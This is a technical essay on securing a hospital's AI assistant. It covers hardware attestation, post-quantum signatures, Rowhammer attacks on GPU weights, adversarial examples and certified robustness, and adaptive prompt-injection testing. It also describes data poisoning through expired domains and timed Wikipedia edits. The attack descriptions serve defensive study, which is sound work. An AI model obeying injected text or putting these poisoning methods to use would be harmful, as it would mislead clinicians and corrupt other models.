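The fastest proof systems still take roughly 40 to 90 times as much computation as an ordinary answer. If the hospital is willing to trust a chip maker, it can instead check what the host is running with an overhead of a few per cent. *Attestation* is a statement about which software and data a machine has loaded, signed by the processor with a hardware key. It comes from a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the host's administrators. The processor encrypts this part's memory and detects attempts to alter it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU.

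The host can keep its usual floating-point software and random sampling, so the hospital doesn't have to approve a separate whole-number version of the model. The same approach works for training, where a protected machine can hash the base model, the dataset, the script and the finished weights, and sign a record of all four. That record is much stronger evidence than one that only the contractor has signed.

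Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, call trusted hardware the only practical way to protect large language model inference. They compared it with homomorphic encryption, which they say can slow a computation 10,000-fold, and with methods that split a calculation among several parties. They did not consider proofs of computation, which have since become much faster.

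### Attestation on the hospital's server, step by step

Suppose the host runs the hospital's model on a server with a TDX processor and an NVIDIA B200 GPU.

1. The processor hashes the first software in the virtual machine before running it. Each piece of software then hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware to the operating system to the program that serves the model. This is called *measured boot*. The hashes accumulate in a register that software can extend but never set to a value of its choice: new value = H(old value, H(next component)). A doctored operating system can't hide, because its hash entered the register before it ran.
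2. The serving program reads the 140 GB of weights from disk, checks them against the maker's signed manifest, and extends the register with the manifest's digest. The processor doesn't do this by itself. The hospital can rely on the result only because the program that does the checking has already been through step 1.
3. The hospital sends a fresh random number.
4. The virtual machine creates a key pair for its connection to the hospital. It hashes the random number together with the public key and passes the result to the processor, which signs it along with the register values and its own firmware version. The GPU signs a second report about its firmware and settings.
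5. The hospital verifies both signatures and follows the certificates up to Intel and NVIDIA. It checks that neither maker has revoked them, that the random number is its own, and that the register values are the expected ones. Only then does it send patient notes over the connection.

Without the random number, the host could replay a report from before it changed the software. Without the connection key, it could pass the hospital's request to an unaltered server and answer the doctors from another one.

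The hospital also has to know which register values to expect. These change with every software update, so the serving software's publisher should sign a list of them with a quantum-resistant signature. Someone also has to read the software's code, because a valid attestation is of little use if the software lets the host's administrators log in and edit the weights.

### What confidential mode costs

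The measurements differ widely, mostly because of software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on the same server with protection on and off. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested an older GPU rented from Google's cloud, and Chrapek and colleagues rented one from Microsoft's.

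| Test | Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Model with 7 billion parameters | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Model with 72 billion parameters | Typically about 1% or less |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unpatched software | Model with 8 billion parameters | 34–39% lower throughput |
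| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched software | Model with 229 billion parameters | About 3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training models with 41 and 43 billion parameters | About 10–13% more time per step |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models because they divide the lost throughput by the slower speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed. They also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

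On a single GPU, encryption hardly affects the arithmetic, and the slowdown comes from communication with the main processor. Each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work, encryption adds about 12 microseconds, and one common serving program does this about 185 times for each step of text generation. That adds 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling the work into fewer, larger pieces removes most of the delay. The unpatched software in the table has a different problem. Its GPU sits idle while each finished token travels back to the processor.

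Copying data to the GPU also becomes much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. The hospital's model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of three, which matters only when the server restarts. The model fits on one B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory, but would need at least two 80 GB H100s. Chrapek and colleagues note that the direct link between H100s is unprotected, so data must take a slower route through the main processor. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the overhead on the newer H200, as on the H100, shrinks as the server handles more requests at once.

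Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in low slowdown figures, and they assumed the hardware was secure. Their training result covers only eight GPUs in a single server. Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of GPUs in many servers, and confidential mode blocks the fast method of moving data between those servers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a measurement of 3 GB/s between protected machines, compared with 40 GB/s between ordinary ones. So the evidence supports "close to normal speed" well for inference and for fine-tuning on one server, but not yet for the largest training runs.

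### The signatures behind the reports

None of the signatures that the hospital checks in step 5 would withstand a quantum computer.

| Technology | Signature on the report | Signatures in the maker's certificate chain |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | ECDSA on the curve P-256 | ECDSA on P-256 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA on P-384 | RSA-4096 |
| NVIDIA H100 | ECDSA on P-384 | ECDSA on P-384 |

With Shor's algorithm, an attacker could recover a chip's private key and sign a valid report for a machine with no protection. The hospital's random number wouldn't help, because the attacker can include it in the forged report. Recovering the maker's root key would be worse, since the attacker could then issue certificates for chips that don't exist. The larger curve and longer RSA key would delay such an attacker only slightly.

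A report that the hospital requests and checks today is safe as long as no quantum computer can yet forge its signature. An attested training record is more exposed, because someone may want to rely on it in ten years.

Replacing these signatures requires new report formats, certificates and verification software. SPDM, the industry protocol that the main processor uses to set up a secure session with the GPU, has supported the post-quantum signature schemes ML-DSA and SLH-DSA since version 1.4, published in 2025. But chips must also implement these schemes, and a new signature on the report gives little protection if an attacker can replace the chip's firmware.

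### Firmware and keys fixed in silicon

When a chip powers on, it first runs a small program that the factory built into read-only memory. This program loads the chip's firmware and runs it only if the maker's signature on it is valid. The program verifies the signature with a public key, which it checks against a hash that the factory burned into one-time fuses. The program and the fuses are the chip's *root of trust*, because everything that runs later depends on them.

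Suppose Intel or NVIDIA released a firmware update that signed reports with ML-DSA, but the chip's built-in program still checked firmware with an elliptic-curve signature. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge a signature on doctored firmware. That firmware would start before everything else, so it could report false measurements or misuse the new ML-DSA key. No later update could fix this, because nobody can rewrite the built-in program.

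Ounsworth (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a discussion on NIST's mailing list, proposed calling this problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later". *AI Supply Chain Security* calls the equivalent risk for signed models "harvest-now, forge-later". Ounsworth's name fits better, because a forger needs only the public key and doesn't have to collect anything in advance.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) made the same point on 2 December 2026, when it urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. It warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection "could create persistent vulnerabilities and require costly hardware replacement", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the agency wants operators to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware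 roots of trust, which may be impossible to update after purchase, and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. The statement doesn't bind a hospital, but the hospital's hosting provider buys similar chips.

Post-quantum replacements for firmware signatures are ready. In slides published by the National Cryptologic Foundation, the NSA recommends the hash-based schemes LMS and XMSS and says that the lead time for changing a root of trust can easily be a decade. These schemes require a reliable count of used keys, which a chip maker with a dedicated signing facility can keep. The program in read-only memory has to be small and free of bugs, and LMS suits it because checking a signature takes little more than the hash function the program already contains.

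Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, that chip makers can build into their own processors and outsiders can inspect. Its first version can check an LMS signature on firmware in addition to an elliptic-curve one. The second version adds circuits for ML-DSA, which also let a chip sign its own reports with a quantum-resistant key. LMS is poorly suited to signing reports because each chip would have to keep an exact count of the signatures it has made. AMD and NVIDIA could use Caliptra to add quantum-resistant attestation to their future chips, but not to processors already in data centres.

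Stern (2026), in slides on the NSA's requirements, advises buyers to make sure that all new hardware can at least be upgraded to full quantum resistance, and adds that this probably requires a quantum-resistant signature at the root of trust. The hospital could ask its host whether its servers can be upgraded this way. A server whose chips already check firmware with LMS or ML-DSA might get quantum-resistant reports through an update, but one that checks only elliptic-curve or RSA signatures will eventually have to be replaced.

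### What a check at load time misses

Attestation describes what the machine loaded, which may differ from what is in its memory an hour later. An attacker who exploits a bug in the serving program can take it over without changing the register values, because those were recorded when the genuine program loaded.

Attackers can alter weights without modifying any software. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. If a program activates one row repeatedly and rapidly, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called *Rowhammer*. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to cause such flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They assumed an attacker who shares the GPU with the victim and can run ordinary programs on it. They found only eight flips in the part of the memory they tested, but a single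 flip in each of five image classifiers reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

The damage is so large because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit weight has five exponent bits, and the first is 0 for any weight of ordinary size. Changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the layer's output. The file on disk is unchanged, so its digest still matches the manifest and the maker's signature is still valid.

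NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn on error-correcting memory (The Hacker News, 2025). Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the GPU repair any single flipped bit in a small block of data. Turning it on can slow inference by up to 10%, according to the researchers' GPUHammer website.

That advice is out of date. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, reports between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPU models with error correction off. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same block, which is more than error correction can repair. With error correction on, an A6000 crashed about once an hour on average, and the researchers could still use the flips to gain control of the system.

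Both papers demonstrate attacks on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Neither shows an attack on the H100 or B200, which use a different type of memory. The hospital can lower the risk by insisting on a GPU that it doesn't share, since the attacker has to run programs on the same card. The host could also periodically rehash the weights in GPU memory, which would catch a lasting change, although perhaps only after the model had given some wrong answers.

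### Physical attacks on attestation keys

The most serious objection to attested hardware is that someone with access to the machine may be able to steal its signing key. In 2025, researchers published several attacks that tap the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, recovered attestation keys with equipment that a determined hobbyist could afford. Anyone who has such a key can sign reports for a machine that offers no protection. TEE.fail showed that a stolen key also undermines confidential GPUs, which depend on the main processor's protection.

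Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks with physical access to the memory connection. NVIDIA said that physical security reduces the risk. That is a reasonable answer for a company that runs protected software in its own locked building, but it is much less reassuring for the hospital, because the host it wants to check owns the building.

Quantum-resistant signatures make no difference here, because the attacker reads the key out of the machine instead of computing it from public information.

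Someone who steals a key from one chip can impersonate that chip anywhere. To limit the damage, the hospital could also accept reports only from a fixed list of chips that an independent auditor has seen in the host's data centre. A key stolen from any other server would then be useless, though the host's own staff might still steal one from a listed chip. For the most important answers, the hospital could also demand a proof of computation, because a stolen attestation key doesn't help anyone prove a false result.

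## The case that adversarial inputs need a different kind of defence

Even if every check described so far succeeds, the wording of a referral letter can lead the assistant to recommend the wrong dose, and the hospital will have a valid proof that the recommendation came from the genuine model.

Researchers call the missing property *robustness*. Most results on it concern images, so suppose the hospital also has a model that sorts chest X-rays into "healthy" and "needs attention". Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter write in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that an attacker can usually make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to see.

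A simple model shows how such small changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "needs attention" if the total is positive. The X-ray has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise shifts each pixel by two of the 255 grey levels, most of the effects cancel out and the total moves by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can instead darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten the rest by the same two levels. Every change then lowers the total, which falls by 3.9. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can also use their weights to work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

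Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent adversarial attacks, because images crafted on one model often fool another. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples in which commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described a picture of a panda as a dog. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

### Unforgeability and robustness side by side

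Unforgeability, as defined earlier, limits every feasible attacker to

Pr[successful forgery] ≤ ε,

where ε is negligible, for example 2⁻¹²⁸. A model f is robust at an input x, whose right answer is y, if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most r.

Researchers usually measure the size of a change in one of two ways. If an attacker changes three pixels by 3, 4 and 12 grey levels, the *ℓ∞ distance* is the largest change, 12. The *ℓ₂ distance* is the square root of 3² + 4² + 12², which is 13. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images for which the model still gives the right answer under attack.

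The designer of a signature scheme decides what counts as a valid signature. They can choose a rule that makes forgery as hard as a problem nobody knows how to solve, then increase the key size until the chance of a forgery is negligible. Nobody can choose the correct reading of an X-ray, because it depends on the patient's lungs. A model only approximates that reading from examples, so its robustness depends on the training data, the model's design and the image, and no setting comparable to key size can reduce its failure rate to 2⁻¹²⁸.

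Robustness also depends on r, the limit the researcher sets on how much the input can change. An attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit. A model that withstands changes of four grey levels may fail at five, or when someone places a coin on the patient's chest before the image is taken.

Valid forgeries can exist under an unforgeable scheme as long as nobody can find them, but a model is robust only if no harmful change exists within the allowed distance of an input, however hard it would be to find. A hardness assumption therefore can't help a model meet this definition, and a quantum computer can't weaken the robustness of a model that does.

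### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to attack the model during training. It took its modern form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and amounts to solving

min over weights θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The trainer takes an X-ray with a known reading and searches for the change within distance r that most increases the current model's error (the inner maximum). The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model reads the altered image correctly (the outer minimum), and repeats this throughout training. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times the usual computation.

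The search doesn't always find the worst change, so the trained model may resist only the attacks used in training. Cohen and colleagues write that the most anyone can say about such a model is that a particular attack failed to fool it. Many defences that looked strong in their original papers later failed. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when researchers retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, most were at least ten percentage points less robust than reported.

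*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that measures robustness with AutoAttack. The table gives the most robust model on each test. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000.

| Test | Largest change allowed | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
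|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂ distance of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 grey levels per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 grey levels per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training clearly helps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all models without it to below 10%. But even when an attack can change each pixel value in an ImageNet image by at most four grey levels, the best listed model misclassifies 38% of images. Defended models also score 3.5 to 17.5 points lower on average, depending on the test, than ordinary models of the same or a similar design when neither is under attack.

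The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. There are fewer medical results. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, *SORA* (2026) reports 84.9% accuracy without an attack and 35.5% with changes of up to eight grey levels. It used a small network and a training method designed for speed, so better results are possible. An older fast method reached 74.9% on unaltered images but only 1.9% under attack. A hospital that tested that model only on ordinary images would not notice this weakness.

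### Randomised smoothing, worked through for an X-ray

*Randomised smoothing* gives a mathematical guarantee for each image.

1. The hospital's software makes many copies of the X-ray and adds random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The model classifies each copy, and the most common answer becomes the final one.
3. From the counts, the software calculates p, a cautious lower bound on the probability that the model gives this answer for a noisy copy.
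4. If p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ₂ distance below R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve at which a share p of the curve lies below. For p = 0.99 it is 2.326, so σ = 0.5 gives

R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

The formula works for any model because it assumes the worst case. The model gets at most 1% of the noisy copies wrong, and Cohen and colleagues show that an attacker benefits most if all of these lie beyond a flat boundary. With these numbers, the boundary is 1.16 away from the original X-ray. If the attacker moves the X-ray 1.0 straight towards it, 63% of the noisy copies still fall on the correct side, so the majority vote is still correct, whereas a move of 1.16 produces a tie.

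For the 224 × 224 X-ray, the guarantee covers changing every pixel by one grey level, which is a distance of 224/255 = 0.88. It doesn't cover changing every pixel by two levels, a distance of 1.76, although few people would see the difference. If only a patch of 10 × 10 pixels is changed, the guarantee covers changes of up to 29 levels.

The certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, so if the model misses a tumour in the unaltered X-ray, the certificate applies to that mistake too. The guarantee can also cause the model to miss real findings. Suppose the model certifies an X-ray as healthy with R = 1.16, and the next X-ray is identical except for a real shadow of 10 × 10 pixels that is 29 levels brighter than the surrounding tissue. The model must call that one healthy as well. The hospital should therefore ask its radiologists how faint a finding can be, and keep R below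 the change that such a finding makes to the image.

Noise with σ = 0.5 is also very heavy, because its standard deviation is half the range from black to white. At that setting, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model classified 57% of images correctly, and only 37% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 1.0. Higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, which may help with full-size medical scans.

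Each certificate took 100,000 runs of the model and 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, with up to a 0.1% chance that the certificate was false. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this chance is too high where security matters. It proposes networks that need no random sampling because their output provably can't change faster than a fixed rate. But the 0.1% chance is the easiest weakness to reduce. If every noisy copy gets the same answer, 688 runs are enough to establish p = 0.99 with a 0.1% chance of error, and 8,828 runs reduce that chance to 2⁻¹²⁸. Extra runs can't correct a wrong answer or stop an attacker from making a larger change than the certificate covers.

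Newer variants are faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims higher certified accuracy in about a tenth of the time. The method treats the network as linear near each image, so its certificates may be only as reliable as that approximation.

An attacker who can't change a smoothed model's answer can sometimes split the vote so evenly that the software returns no answer. For the hospital, that is much better than a wrong answer, but if an attacker did it to every X-ray, the radiologists would have to read them all themselves.

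Medical use is at an early stage, according to *CalCErt* (2026). *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images. It adds noise only to the image, so the certificate does not cover changes to the question's wording.

Defences against adversarial inputs are difficult to extend to text because there is no good measure of distance between texts. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a medical letter adds one character and could kill the patient, while rewriting the whole letter may leave its meaning unchanged.

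### What adaptive testing found about prompt injection

The misleading referral letter may be a *prompt injection*, text that a model is given to read but treats as an instruction. Developers have tried to prevent this by training models to ignore such text, warning them about it, and screening the input with a second model.

Whether such a defence appears to work depends on how it is tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker is *adaptive*, meaning they learn how the defence works and change their approach when an attempt fails. According to the paper, language models are tested less well in this respect than image classifiers were a decade earlier.

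*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defences against an automated attacker, which adapted over hundreds of rounds and tried more than 20,000 times to extract secrets from the models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

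That result is encouraging but probably applies only partly to the hospital. A program can easily search a reply for a secret it has been given, but it has no correct dose for each patient to compare the reply with. It could still block any dose above a drug's safe maximum, which would stop the most dangerous errors but not a dose within the normal range that is harmful for a particular patient.

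Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but 66% at the largest budget. Extra guesses give an attacker almost no advantage in forging a signature.

Some newer systems check every action an assistant tries to take against fixed rules outside the model. The hospital's rules could, for example, let its assistant draft a prescription but never send one. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* described whether such systems would withstand strong adaptive attacks as still unknown.

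### Signing the inputs

Cryptography can help with some crafted inputs if the input itself is signed. Suppose the X-ray machine has its own private key and signs each image along with the patient number and the time, and the hospital's software rejects images without a valid signature. If an intruder on the hospital's network alters an X-ray on its way to the model, the software will reject it, because changing even one pixel by one grey level makes the signature invalid. Against tampering between the machine and the model, a signature protects the X-ray better than any robustness defence.

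A digital signature doesn't help if the deception is in the scene being recorded. A car's camera, for example, would correctly sign a photograph of a stop sign with misleading stickers on it.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a format for signed photographs. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) advise against relying on the format yet for journalism or legal evidence. They stress that a file's history doesn't show whether its content is true. They also found that someone can replace the timestamp unnoticed, and that on one phone the signature doesn't cover the location data.

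Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon suspended the service that gave cameras their certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as they didn't connect to Nikon's cloud. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's checking tool still accepted the signature afterwards, because the C2PA specification doesn't require software to check for revoked certificates. A hospital that signs its X-rays would have to make that check compulsory.

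These signatures would not withstand a quantum computer either. The Docs.rs documentation for C2PA's software kit, *c2pa 0.82.1*, lists only RSA and elliptic-curve schemes for signing.

The hospital's assistant also reads the output of other programs, such as a drug database. If the database signs its replies, an attacker can't pass off text in a referral letter as an official dose. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes software that issues a signed receipt containing a hash of the output for each use of a tool. The software has no function for signing untrusted text, so such text can't get a receipt that marks it as verified. The receipts use the elliptic-curve scheme Ed25519, which Shor's algorithm breaks.

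According to *Beyond Training* (2026), two of four commercial vendors sign the calls that a model makes to its tools, but outsiders can't use the signatures to verify where a call came from.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) presents a check on an assistant's stored memory. The software uses a hash function to compute a value called an HMAC from each record and a secret key, then adds it to the record. A separate program discards records with a missing or wrong HMAC before the model sees them. Shor's algorithm doesn't help an attacker here because there is no public key. But according to the paper, an attacker can get around the check by placing the same text in a fake tool reply, so every untrusted source needs a check.

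Even if every source signs, a valid signature only identifies the sender. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the replies of hosted language models, states that its signatures don't prove a reply is true. A family doctor's office might sign a referral letter that quotes a patient's email containing the injected text. The hospital also has to read messages from people who have no key it trusts. Signing inputs reduces the number of people who can attack unnoticed and makes the others easier to trace, but the model still needs protection from the remaining attackers.

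### A learning task in which the attacker needs to forge a signature

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether a hardness assumption could make a classifier itself robust. They defined a game that combines the two definitions above. The attacker receives an input with its correct label, may change a limited number of the input's bits, and wins if the classifier then gives a wrong label without reporting tampering. As in the game for signatures, the attacker can only do a feasible amount of computation.

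They then construct a task in which such an attacker has almost no advantage. In the hospital example, each input consists of an X-ray, a short signature on it, and the public key for checking the signature. The classifier first verifies the signature. If it is valid, the classifier passes the X-ray to an ordinary, vulnerable model. Otherwise, it reports tampering. An attacker who alters the X-ray must also forge a signature for the altered version, so the attacker can barely raise the error rate above the vulnerable model's normal level. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find a valid signature by trying every possibility, and because the signature is short, the altered example would still be within the allowed distance.

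The key is included in each example because a learning algorithm, by definition, receives only examples. Each example has a fresh key, so an attacker could substitute their own. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the key with an error-correcting code. A simple code repeats each bit five times and takes a majority vote, so an attacker has to change three copies to flip one bit. The proof uses more efficient codes, and replacing a key takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

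Each key signs only one example, so a one-time signature scheme built from hash functions should be enough, and the argument should then also hold against quantum attackers. A second construction is for cases where the classifier must always give an answer, such as when a self-driving car reads a traffic sign. An attacker with realistic computing power almost never succeeds against this construction, but one with unlimited computing power can make the classifier no better than a coin toss. The construction works only for a specially designed task and can't be added to an existing model.

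The result is the first proof that computational hardness can make a classifier more robust. Garg and colleagues also prove the converse, that any such gap between feasible and unlimited attackers requires hard computational problems. But the robustness in their main construction comes entirely from the signature, and the model behind it is as easy to fool as before. The limit on changed bits is also artificial, because a real attacker could replace the whole key and sign the altered X-ray with their own. To prevent that, the hospital would have to know the machine's key in advance, and the scheme would then be ordinary signing of X-rays. Garg and colleagues left open whether hardness can protect the classification of natural images, which arrive without signatures.

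### Integrity checks and robustness defences compared

| Defence | What it assumes | What it guarantees | How it fails | Does a quantum computer matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a model or dataset | Nobody can forge the signature or steal the key | The files are the ones the signer vouched for | The signer vouches for a bad file, or nobody checks | Yes for RSA and elliptic curves; no practical attack known on ML-DSA or SLH-DSA |
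| Proof of computation | The commitment is secure and the checking software has no serious bugs | The stated model gave this output for this input | The right model gives a wrong answer | Yes if the commitment uses elliptic curves |
| Attestation | The chip is sound and its key is secret | The machine loaded the stated software and data | Someone extracts the key or changes memory after loading | Yes for the chips in use today |
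| Signed input | The device or tool keeps its key safe | The input comes from that source, unaltered | The source itself passes on a misleading scene or text | Yes for C2PA and Ed25519 receipts; not in practice for HMAC |
| Adversarial training | Real attacks resemble those used in training | Nothing formal; it raises accuracy under the attacks tested | A stronger attack or a larger change | No; ordinary computers already find these inputs |
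| Randomised smoothing | The change is smaller than R | The same answer, with a small, known chance of error | The answer was wrong to begin with, or the change is larger | No; it holds against unlimited computing power |
| Fixed rules outside a language model | The rules describe what is harmful | The system blocks any output or action that breaks a rule | A harmful answer complies with every rule | Only if the rules rely on signatures it can forge |

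## How much data poisoning an integrity check can stop

An integrity check can catch data poisoning only if the attacker changes the data after someone has vouched for it. It catches an intruder who relabels patient records on a vendor's download server, but not a labeller who enters the same wrong labels before the vendor signs the data. It also misses an attacker who holds a valid key, such as an employee with access to the vendor's signing account.

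### Links that change hands

Publishers of many large image datasets distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. One such list, LAION-5B, covers five billion images that would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone who trains on it has to download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list.

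By the time someone downloads a dataset from its list of links, some of the websites have new owners. A domain registration lapses when the owner stops paying, and anyone can then buy the domain and decide what every link to it returns. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this *split-view poisoning*, because the dataset's publisher and the person who trains the model see different content behind the same link. They looked up the domains in ten datasets and found that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M (2021) and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces, were on expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

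An attack can succeed with only 1,000 poisoned images. Carlini and colleagues replaced that many in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it that matches images with captions. The model then misclassified an image they had chosen in 60% of cases. In a second test, they got a filter for unsafe content to flag a chosen image more than 90% of the time. An attacker who buys a domain can't edit the captions, so the researchers replaced only images whose existing captions suited the attack, on domains that cost $1,000 in total.

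To find out whether anyone still downloads these datasets, they bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but their server returned only error messages. They found no sign that anyone had already carried out the attack. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

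Stored hashes prevent split-view poisoning. The publisher lists each image's hash next to its link, and the download tool discards any image that doesn't match its hash. The list still needs a quantum-resistant signature.

The protection also depends on when the publisher computes the hashes. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Hashes computed when the publisher first visited each page would have protected those images. If the publisher had downloaded everything again on release day and hashed those copies, some of the hashes could have matched an attacker's images.

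### What hashing costs, and who has adopted it

Images on the web usually change for harmless reasons, such as a website recompressing or cropping them. A cryptographic hash check rejects these images just as it rejects ones an attacker has altered. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would therefore have discarded 62% of the images still online, nearly all of them probably harmless.

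A *perceptual hash*, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would save most of them. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider it a meaningful defence.

After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Three datasets published after the first version of their paper still came without hashes. Publishing hashes also isn't enough, because PubFig and FaceScrub, another collection of faces, already had them, but nearly all the download scripts people used didn't check them.

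### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its text for others to train on, so it doesn't have the problem of expired links. But anyone can edit an article, and volunteers usually need at least a few minutes to undo vandalism. If the copying program reaches the article during those minutes, the bad edit stays in that copy permanently, even after volunteers remove it from the website. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning*.

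An attacker can work out when to make the edit. At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, in order of ID number and at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could use the timing of the previous copy to predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. Roughly a third of reversions took longer than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across other languages. They made no edits themselves, and expect that limits on editing and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

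Hashing the copy wouldn't help, because the hash would cover the malicious edit too, so the defence has to come earlier. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took an average of 2.5 hours to undo a bad edit, the edit would be in place when its article was copied only about one time in ten. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would catch 90% of malicious edits, and that a five-minute delay would catch 50%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

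For an ordinary web crawl, even a waiting period would achieve little, because most websites have no editors looking for malicious changes.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, so the percentage of training data they poison is the wrong measure. Until recently, researchers usually used that percentage, which made large models look safer because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could place.

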